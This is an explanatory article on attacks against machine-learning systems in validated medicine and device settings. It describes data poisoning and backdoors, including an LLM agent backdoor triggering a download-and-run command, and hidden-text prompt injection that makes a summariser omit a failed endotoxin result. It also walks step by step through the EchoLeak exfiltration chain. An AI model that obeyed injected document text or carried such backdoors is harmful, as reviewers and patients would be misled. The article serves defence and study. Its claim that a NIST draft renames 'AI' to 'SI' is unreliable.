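# Machine-learning security threats in validated medicine and medical-device systems, and how they must be documented

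## What is a validated system, and what do ordinary threat models leave out?

In the medicine and medical-device industries, a validated system is a computerised system whose owner has documented evidence that it consistently does what its intended use requires. For medicines, the duty to validate comes from GxP, the "good practice" rules that govern manufacturing, laboratory, clinical and other regulated work. Device makers are subject to comparable rules.

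Many of these systems now contain machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on data. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 such medical devices (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). People can attack a trained model through its training data, inputs and outputs. A system can be open to all of these attacks even if the company's validation file for it is complete and honest.

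### How a company validates a system

Suppose a company fills vials with an injectable medicine and wants a camera and a trained model to accept or reject each one. The company starts with the intended use, an approved description of the system's purpose, its inputs and the human role. For example, the system might inspect clear 10 ml vials of one product under the line's fixed lighting, with an inspector rechecking every reject. The wording matters because tests on clear glass don't validate the system for amber glass.

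The company then writes a user requirements specification. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU's guideline on computerised systems in medicine manufacture, this specification describes the functions the company needs, based on a documented risk assessment, and the company keeps each requirement traceable throughout the system's life. A visiting regulator should be able to pick a requirement such as "must reject cracked vials" and trace it to the test that checks it.

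The acceptance test is the pre-approved test that the system must pass before use, with pass criteria fixed in advance. For the vials, the company might collect 1,000 defective units and require the model to reject at least 995 of them. (These numbers are invented; a real company has to justify its own from the risk assessment.) The European Commission says that testing should particularly consider parameter limits, data limits and error handling, and that the file should report any deviations. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean tuning a model on held-out data, so a data scientist's "validation accuracy" cannot replace an acceptance test.

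Once the system is running, the company follows change control, which means it records and assesses every change to the software or configuration and retests where needed. The system itself generates an audit trail that records changes and deletions of important data, with the reasons. The company also carries out periodic reviews of incidents, upgrades, performance and security, among other things, to confirm that the system is still in what the Commission calls a "valid state".

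The more usual phrase is "validated state". A system is in a validated state as long as its validation evidence covers its current configuration and use. A 2025 draft revision of Annex 11 gives the idea more weight by making the maintenance of a validated state throughout a system's lifecycle the first of eight principles, according to PharmOut's consultancy summary, *Annex 11 Computerised Systems in Consultation* (2025). ProPharma's comparison, *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, shows that the draft would also widen the purpose of the periodic review. Reviewers would have to confirm that the system still fits its intended use and decide whether it needs revalidation.

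All of this evidence concerns one configuration, tested on inputs that the company chose. A decent sample tends to reveal wear, bugs and honest mistakes, but an attacker can look for an input that the sample left out, or create one. The Commission's 2011 security clauses help little with this because they deal almost entirely with access, such as keys, pass cards, passwords and records of who was given access. The 2025 draft published by PIC/S, the co-operation scheme for medicine inspectorates, has a section on security separate from identity and access management.

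### Two example systems

Both of the following systems are invented, though neither is far-fetched.

The inspection model is the vial camera example in more detail. Engineers gathered images from the line over several months, trained inspectors labelled each one as good or defective, and a data scientist trained an image classifier on the result. The model is static, meaning its parameters do not change with new data during use. The camera sends each image to a computer beside the line, where the model gives it a score, and a threshold turns the score into a signal for the arm that pushes rejects off the belt. The result also goes into the batch record, which the person who certifies the batch for release will read. Operators clean the lens and can move the lights, the camera vendor's engineer logs in remotely for maintenance, and quality staff approve changes.

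The document assistant summarises supplier documents, such as certificates and notices of changed materials, and deviation reports, which staff write when production departs from the approved procedure. It uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose language model that another company supplies and hosts. When a reviewer opens a case, the tool collects the relevant documents, places them after fixed instructions that the company's own developers wrote, and sends the whole text to the host. The host returns a summary, which the reviewer reads before deciding what to do. Operators write some of the input text, but suppliers, who have no account on the system, write a good deal more.

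The company's responsibilities differ between the two. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of software-security practitioners, makes a company that trains its own model responsible for the training data, the training pipeline and the decision to release. With a hosted model, the supplier runs the model and its servers, while the customer is still responsible for the prompts, the retrieved documents, the permissions and the handling of outputs. OWASP advises recording these responsibilities for each component, because real products mix the arrangements. The inspection model could easily be a mixture, because if the data scientist started from a pretrained network that someone else had published, part of the company's model has an outside supplier.

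### How a conventional threat model works

A threat model is a structured list of what someone could attack in a system, who would attack it, how they would do it and what harm would result. Security engineers usually start from a data-flow diagram. For a critical system, the company should already have the information to draw one, since the Commission expects an up-to-date description of data flows, interfaces and security measures.

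The engineers mark the assets on the diagram, which for the vial line include the model file, the reject signal and the batch record. They draw trust boundaries where data or commands pass from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one, as happens with the vendor's remote login. They list plausible attackers, such as a ransomware gang, an angry operator, or someone who has broken into the vendor's systems. Then they look up each component's known vulnerabilities, which are published flaws in particular versions of a product, and install the maker's patches. Where no patch exists, they add another control, such as a firewall rule.

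This catches a lot in machine-learning systems too. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 machine-learning medical devices by hand and judged 11 of them open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds crafted data to the model in use, often through a connected third-party device. One of the 15 detects diabetic eye disease in images from a retinal camera that ships with a Windows 7 computer, a weakness that can be recognized without any knowledge of machine learning. Martin R gave similar cases in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, had a flaw that let a remote attacker read any file on the machine running it, and the fix was to upgrade. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a real component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning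 framework, and many users installed the wrong one.

Some weaknesses remain after patching. Mitra and colleagues argue that current assessment methods concentrate on flaws in algorithms, hardware, software and firmware, and often overlook the weaknesses of the model itself. In the public summaries that makers had submitted to the FDA, they found that over 65% of the machine-learning devices had either no information about a security assessment method or one that they considered inadequate. A public summary can omit work that the maker did, and the researchers who judged the methods inadequate were proposing their own. These caveats less easily explain why no summary before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment at all, though the researchers acknowledge that makers have mentioned it more often in recent years.

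### Three assumptions that machine learning breaks

Conventional threat modelling assumes that someone has written the system's behaviour in code that others can review, that data and instructions are separate, and that answering a query reveals only the answer.

The source code that runs the inspection model is generic. It contains nothing about cracks and could equally well sort other kinds of images. The model rejects a cracked vial because of a large file of numbers set by training, and a reviewer cannot work out the rule by reading them. The people who supplied and labelled the training images therefore helped write the program, although a conventional threat model would probably treat their work as data entry, if it listed them at all. The model will also produce an answer for every image it receives, including kinds that nobody considered. An engineer cannot patch it by correcting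 a faulty line of code, and retraining produces a new model that needs its own tests.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can give for some of their algorithms. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and the next attack may defeat them. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. That model fits awkwardly with a validation file that a company completes before use and revisits at intervals, though the company can record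 monitoring results in its periodic reviews and handle updates through change control.

In SQL injection, a decades-old attack, someone types a database command into a form field, and software that fails to separate data from instructions executes it. The standard remedy is to pass the command and the data separately. A language model receives both in one channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this. In the document assistant, the developers' instructions and a supplier's certificate reach the model as one text, so anyone who can send the company a certificate can try to add instructions. A data-flow diagram shows only a document arriving for someone to read. The inspection model takes no instructions, so it does not have this problem.

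In an ordinary records system, securing a query means checking whether the user may see the record. A trained model's answers also carry traces of its training data and parameters, and someone who collects enough answers may be able to infer either. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this can happen even when the developers kept the data confidential during training. Their example is a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a person's record was in the training set is itself a breach of privacy. A diagnostic device trained on patient records is therefore more exposed than either of the example systems. The vial images reveal nothing about patients, and the risk to the company is that an attacker copies its model, which could help them prepare another attack. The documents and instructions that the document assistant receives contain more confidential information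 than its training data does.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as the inspection model, separately from generative ones, such as the document assistant. They leave out both conventional attacks on the underlying computers and failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. A company therefore needs its conventional threat model as well as their list. Their guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept.

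Attacks on machine-learning systems can be classified partly by stage and goal. An attacker can interfere while developers are training the model or after it is deployed. The attacker's goal may be an availability breakdown, which keeps people from using the system when they need it, as when a filling line has to stop. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, as when a cracked vial passes inspection. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the data or the model. For generative systems, a fourth goal is misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

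The last column of the table shows the access each attack requires. "Queries" means the attacker can submit inputs and see the results. "Outside resources" are materials, such as documents and web pages, that a generative system reads while running.

| Attack | Definition | Stage | Goal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | Training | Availability, integrity | Training data |
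| Targeted poisoning | Poisoning that changes the output on a few chosen inputs | Training | Integrity | Training data |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger | Training, then deployment | Integrity; in generative systems also privacy | Training data and inputs, or source code |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with the model or its parameters | Training | Availability, integrity | The model |
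| Evasion | Altering an input, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output | Deployment | Integrity | Inputs or queries |
| Energy-latency attack | Sending inputs that make the model slow and costly to run | Deployment | Availability | Queries |
| Model extraction | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Model inversion | Reconstructing features of the training data from a model's outputs | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
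| Membership inference | Working out from the outputs whether a given record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Property inference | Working out an overall property of the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Training data extraction | Getting a generative model to reproduce its training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Prompt extraction | Getting a language model to reveal its hidden instructions | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
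| Direct prompt injection | A user types text that the model treats as an instruction against its operator's wishes | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Such text arrives in a document or tool result | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Outside resources |

Most of these entries have an identifier (evasion is NISTAML.022) that a company can cite in its own files.

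Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and value white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. But the worst case is plausible for the inspection model. If the vendor's remote login reaches the model file, an intruder who takes over that login has the parameters and perhaps the means to replace them. Someone who can add images to the training collection but cannot choose the labels, because the inspectors assign them, can still attempt "clean-label" poisoning, which assumes the attacker has no control over labels. A supplier who sends documents to the document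 assistant knows almost nothing about the model, cannot query it and never sees a summary, but can still attempt indirect prompt injection because that requires control over only one document.

The 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still the final version. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), came out on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through software tools, and NIST (2026) announced a separate index of attacks on these systems. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, so a search for "AI" may miss relevant passages. The document assistant only writes summaries for a person to read, which the 2025 categories cover well enough. If the company later allowed it to close deviations or write to suppliers,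 the draft would be the better guide.

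## How can a model trained on poisoned data pass its acceptance tests?

An attacker who tampers with training data can aim for errors that an acceptance test is unlikely to trigger. The model then passes, and the test report is accurate about everything that was tested. How well this works depends on the kind of error the attacker wants.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

The crudest attack, untargeted degradation, makes the model worse overall. An attacker with access to the vial images could flip training labels at random, marking some cracked vials as good and some sound ones as defective. Acceptance tests are well suited to catching this because the damage appears on ordinary inputs.

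Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained a fraction ε of corrupted material, and compared how well each one predicted clean text. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

They also proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the exponent a should generally equal 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents, however, were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. In a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, Halder and colleagues derived exponents below 2, so a little poison does more damage than the smooth case suggests. Dilution is therefore not a reliable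 defense. Still, if the loss in performance is too small to fail a well-designed acceptance test, the model performs about as well on ordinary inputs as the company required.

A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs, such as the vials of one product or questions on one subject, and leaves other outputs unchanged. Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.001%, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*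 reports the same increase for prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but no change in scores on standard language benchmarks.

The benchmarks missed the damage because they did not cover it. The provoking prompts revealed it, so a company that knew which subject to worry about could have written a test for it. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of biomedical facts. According to the review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of its alarms were false.

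Backdoors are harder to test for, since the wrong answer appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. For images, the standard method comes from BadNets, a 2019 attack by Gu and colleagues. As the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes it, the attacker stamps a small visible patch on a modest fraction of the training images and relabels them, and the model is then trained as usual. The trained model usually puts patched images in the class the attacker chose, and its accuracy on clean images barely drops.

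### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker chooses some training examples but does not control what the company does with them. This makes poisoning a two-level optimisation problem. Let D be the clean training data, P the attacker's examples (at most k of them), and θ(P) the parameters the company ends up with.

- The company solves the inner problem: θ(P) is the θ that minimises the training loss on D and P together.
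- The attacker solves the outer problem: choose P to maximise S(θ(P)), subject to E(θ(P)) ≤ E₀ + δ.

S is the success of the attack, for example the share of cracked vials with the trigger that the model accepts. E is the model's error on ordinary inputs, E₀ is what that error would be without the poison, and δ is the increase that the attacker expects nobody to notice. The attacker looks for the few examples that will make the attack most successful once the company has trained on them, while leaving ordinary performance about the same.

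An acceptance test estimates something close to ordinary performance, so an attacker who meets the constraint on that performance has planned for the model to pass. An untargeted attack has no such constraint, and S is the model's error.

Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every candidate P and knowledge of D that most outsiders lack. BadNets skips the optimisation. Its patch is easy to learn and predicts the false label perfectly, so the model learns to link the two during ordinary training.

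### Routes into the data

Labelling contractors have the most direct route to poisoning the data because they can change individual labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often buy data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the practicality of this route has been studied less than that of poisoning through the public web.

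Shared datasets can contain images from contributors the company has never met. The attack in *BadPatches* (2025) assumes that someone adds images containing triggers that resemble ordinary artefacts. On a vial line, such a trigger might look like a streak of glare.

If the company starts from a pretrained network, the network's publisher may have controlled the data and the whole training process. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the supplier had this control and that the customer must inspect the finished model without knowing the trigger.

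Retraining on production data can also introduce poisoned data, even if the model is static. Suppose the company trains a new version of the inspection model every year on images from the line. Inspectors recheck and label the rejected vials, but nobody rechecks the accepted ones. If the company uses the old model's output to label those, the image of each cracked vial it accepted enters the next training set labeled as good. An operator who can put vials in front of the camera can add a mislabeled image for every cracked vial the old model accepts.

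The document assistant's retrieval store, the collection of documents that it searches for relevant text, isn't training data, but tampering with it has a similar effect. If someone adds a false specification with a looser limit on particles, the assistant may repeat that limit in its summaries. No parameter changes, so an acceptance test from before the document arrived says nothing about it. The repair is much easier than for a poisoned model, since the company can delete the document. (Documents that contain hidden instructions are prompt injection, which the next section covers.)

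### A backdoor in the inspection model

Suppose the company sends 50,000 vial images to a contractor for labelling (the numbers in this example are invented). One of the contractor's staff finds 200 images of cracked vials, adds a small blue dot near the base of each vial and labels the images "good". During training, the model learns to reject cracks. It also learns that a blue dot means "good" whatever else the image shows, because nothing else explains those 200 labels.

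Now suppose that such a dot turns up by chance on one vial in a million. The probability that a test of 10,000 images contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

Even that overstates the company's chances, because a dot on a sound vial reveals nothing. If 1,000 of the test vials are defective, the probability that at least one of them has a dot is about 0.1%. One dotted defective vial would lower the sensitivity (the share of defective vials that the model rejects) by only a tenth of a percentage point. With the pass mark from the previous section, 995 rejects out of 1,000, a model that would have scored 998 scores 997 and passes. The company would need to test about three million defective vials to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a dot.

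The model could also pass with a more common trigger. If one vial in 500 had a dot, about two of the 1,000 defective vials would have one, and the model could miss both and still pass. A common trigger is riskier for the attacker, though, because it causes accidental misses in production that somebody may investigate.

To use the backdoor, an attacker has to mark each vial they want the model to accept. Putting a dot on the camera window would be simpler, but the dot would appear in every image, so the model would stop rejecting vials and an alarm on the reject rate would expose the attack. Marking individual vials avoids this, and nobody re-inspects a cracked vial once the model has accepted it.

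The origin of the test images also matters. If the data scientist sets aside a random fifth of the contractor's images for testing, about 40 of the poisoned ones end up in the test set. The model accepts these cracked vials, which matches their false labels, so about 40 errors count as correct answers. The company can prevent this by collecting the test images separately and having its own inspectors label them. The contractor then has no influence on the test, and the score is a fair estimate for the kinds of vial in the test. But the poisoned images are still in the training data, so the model still accepts a cracked vial with a blue dot.

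### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A larger test would eventually include a simple trigger such as a blue dot. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape any feasible amount of testing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor built from a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. A malicious trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a component that changes the output whenever the input contains a valid signature. The key holder can then get any answer they want by slightly changing any input. A tester without the key can query both the original and the altered model and still cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would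 require forging a signature. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy on any test set. This guarantee covers only testers who send queries, not those who open the model file.

In the second construction, the trainer runs a standard algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even a tester who has the full model and the training data cannot efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

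Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved, and they rule out detection only by tests that run in a reasonable time. The second construction applies to two simple types of model, Random Fourier Features and networks with one hidden layer of random units, but not to the deep networks in typical image classifiers. The attacker must also be the one who trains the model, so the results concern a company that buys its model or outsources the training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not meet this standard of undetectability, since statistical methods can pick up its traces.

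Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, made the last point more precise for backdoors that an attacker installs only through labels. If training on labelled examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for this defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the poisoned model to learn.

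Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the poisoned models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on all 16 numbers through a secret key, both groups of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

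This is of limited help to the vial company because the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and a company that has never seen the blue dot has none. After an incident, it might recover some of the marked vials and work out the rule. Defenders can also search for inputs that set off the backdoor, a technique called trigger inversion. In Kaneko's tests, this worked well for triggers that combined one or two strings but mostly failed to supply enough good examples for combinations of ten.

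### Experiments on language models

The company that runs the document assistant did not train the model and can't inspect the training text. The supplier may have trained it on a large part of the public web, but that volume would not necessarily make any poisoned text harmless.

The number of documents needed to poison a model did not grow with the model's size in experiments by Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over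 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model.

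The study tested simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more harmful backdoor through the later stages of training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like changelogs, forum answers and similar technical text, and stated as fact that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script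 from the attacker's site.

After all the clean training, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. It never produced the command on a standard set of prompts without the trigger. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model, so an ordinary capability test would not have detected the poisoning. The trigger is also more practical than the blue dot because the victim's own files supply it. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant, the success rate was 10.5%.

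This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Based on the rates that Hu and colleagues give, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour, not to every attack.

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has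 to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Half a million documents would take nearly 400 million pages.

The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, and the larger models kept proportionally less of it after clean fine-tuning. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success rose from 13.1% to 92.7% as the models grew. The studies planted different behaviours and used different later training, so it is hard to say how either result would apply to the much larger models a supplier would host.

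### Defences for training data

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who labelled it and when, but it cannot show that the labeller was honest. It is most useful once the company suspects poisoning, because the company can use it to find every image that one contractor handled and every model trained on those images. For a hosted model, the customer depends on whatever records the supplier kept.

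A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint if the hash function is a modern one. If the company hashes the training set and later gets the same value, the data has not changed since it was hashed. But if the contractor's 200 poisoned images were already in the delivery when the company hashed it, every later check will still match. The company also has to store the hashes where an intruder who alters the data can't replace them.

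Hashing each image on the camera computer before the contractor receives it helps somewhat, because a dot added later with an image editor will cause a mismatch. It will not detect a false label or a dot painted on the glass before the camera took the picture.

Relabelling a random sample of training images is much more likely to reveal the poisoning than testing for the trigger, because one in 250 training images is poisoned, while the trigger appears on only one production vial in a million. If the company's own inspectors relabel 500 training images, they have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 poisoned ones. With an honest error rate of 1%, they would expect to find about five honest mistakes and two poisoned images, and someone would have to notice that two of the seven mislabelled vials have a blue dot. Relabelling fails against clean-label poisoning, because the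 labels are already correct.

Companies can also screen the data automatically for unusual examples. For text, the published results vary with the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching all the poison with no false alarms. One possible reason, which *TraceGuard* (2026) gives in discussing image and text data, is that filters usually judge examples one at a time, while an attack depends on the combined effect of many examples that may each look normal.

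In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to feel warmly about a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to general questions. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject and trained other models on the rest. When the subject was the United Kingdom, these models still came to name it as a favourite far more often. The researchers tried 11 defences, including one that paraphrased every answer, and none stopped the attack consistently. A judge given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Filtering is still worth doing, because simpler filters caught every example of an older attack that used a visible trigger word.

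Phantom Transfer, however, needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. The main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, and the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the work of Souly and colleagues. An attacker would probably have to supply much of the fine-tuning data. That could happen if a company buys all of it from one vendor, but is less likely if the attacker posts comments on websites.

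If the company finds poison, or can't rule it out, it can retrain the model on data it trusts. Retraining from scratch on images that its own staff took and labelled removes whatever the old data put into the model, but it is expensive, and the new model needs its own acceptance test. Retraining only part of the model, or briefly fine-tuning a pretrained network on clean images, is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can persist through such updates, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted remained after several stages of clean training. The document assistant's owner cannot retrain the hosted model and would have to change suppliers or check the outputs.

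The vial company can also check the model's outputs by having inspectors examine a random sample of the accepted vials. Suppose an attacker has marked 500 cracked vials in a batch of 100,000, and the model has accepted them all. If the inspectors look at 200 accepted vials, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of the marked vials. If the attacker has marked only five, the chance is about 1%.

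## How does prompt injection work, and how well can it be stopped?

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to get a language model to read text that it will treat as an instruction, such as a hidden line in a supplier's certificate. Unlike data poisoning, the attack doesn't require tampering with training data.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

A parameterised query, the standard remedy for SQL injection, works because a database handles commands and data differently. The developer writes the command with a gap, such as "find the supplier called ___", and the database fixes the command's meaning before it fills the gap. If someone types a database command into the gap, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

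A language model has no such step. It takes a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The document assistant's developers may put their instructions in one field and the supplier's certificate in another, but the host joins the two into a single sequence with markers between them. The model learns in training to give more weight to text after certain markers, but this is only a tendency, and a well-worded passage in the certificate can overcome it.

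*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. This is indirect injection, because the candidate never uses the software. Direct injection is less of a worry for the document assistant, since its users are the company's own reviewers, who have little reason to attack it.

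People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in a Microsoft product, lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among its examples of injection. A jailbreak gets a model to break its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to make a poison, but an injected instruction can make the model do something no maker would forbid, such as leaving a line out of a summary. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to prevent this kind of injection.

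A jailbreaker can also keep trying within one conversation, whereas a prompt injection hidden in a supplier's certificate gets only one attempt. When the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns, VentureBeat reported.

### A failed result goes missing

Suppose the company buys mannitol, an ingredient of its injectable medicine, and the supplier sends a certificate with ten test results for each batch. In one batch, the level of endotoxins (fever-causing fragments of bacteria) is 4.1 units per gram, against a limit of 2.5. The certificate gives the true result. However, someone at the supplier has added a line in white letters on the white page, asking any AI system that summarises the document to leave out results above their limits. (The case and its numbers are fictional.)

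When a reviewer opens the case, the document assistant extracts the text from the file. Extraction software often collects the characters and ignores their colour, so the white line can reach the model. If the model follows it, the summary lists nine results within their limits and does not mention endotoxins. The reviewer, who has read hundreds of similar summaries, approves the batch.

The summary is the only false item in the company's records. The original certificate is on file with the failed result, and the audit trail correctly records who approved the batch and when. The acceptance test may also have been sound, since the company ran it on certificates without injected instructions, and the tool still summarises those correctly.

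A dishonest supplier may prefer hidden text to printing a false number, because a false number would be forgery and hidden text lets the supplier later point out that it disclosed the failure. The attacker may also be a single employee who can edit the supplier's document template but not its laboratory results.

So far, the attacker can only influence what a reviewer reads. If the company lets the tool write to quality records, the same white line could close a deviation or mark the batch as meeting its specification, and everyone who later relied on that record would be misinformed. If the tool can send email, the attacker could ask it to send deviation reports or other suppliers' documents. Email would also let the attacker see whether an attack had worked, which would help them improve the next one. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access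 to every software tool the model can call.

### EchoLeak

A model may be able to send data out even if it cannot send email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's messages and files to answer questions, could not send email on its own. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could still use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

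Reddy and Gujral describe four steps, each of which got past a different defence:

1. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector did not flag it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files. Following the email's instructions, it placed confidential data inside the web address of a link. Microsoft's filter removed links from answers but missed one way of formatting them.
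3. The attacker had Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything.
4. The software loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web pages on request, so the attacker routed the data through it.

The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. The email had also instructed Copilot not to mention it as a source.

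Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before anyone published the details, and customers did not have to do anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that any took place. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE gives the flaw's official category as "command injection" in its database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). That category suggests the comparison with older attacks that David C considers dangerous.

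The document assistant only writes summaries, which is more or less all Copilot did. If the company displays the summaries in a browser window that loads images, a supplier's document might cause data to be sent out in the same way. Displaying the summaries as plain text would prevent this and takes very little effort.

Monitoring the company's own network may not be enough to detect prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the feature search for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. The provider's servers sent the request, so the user's computer might have no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

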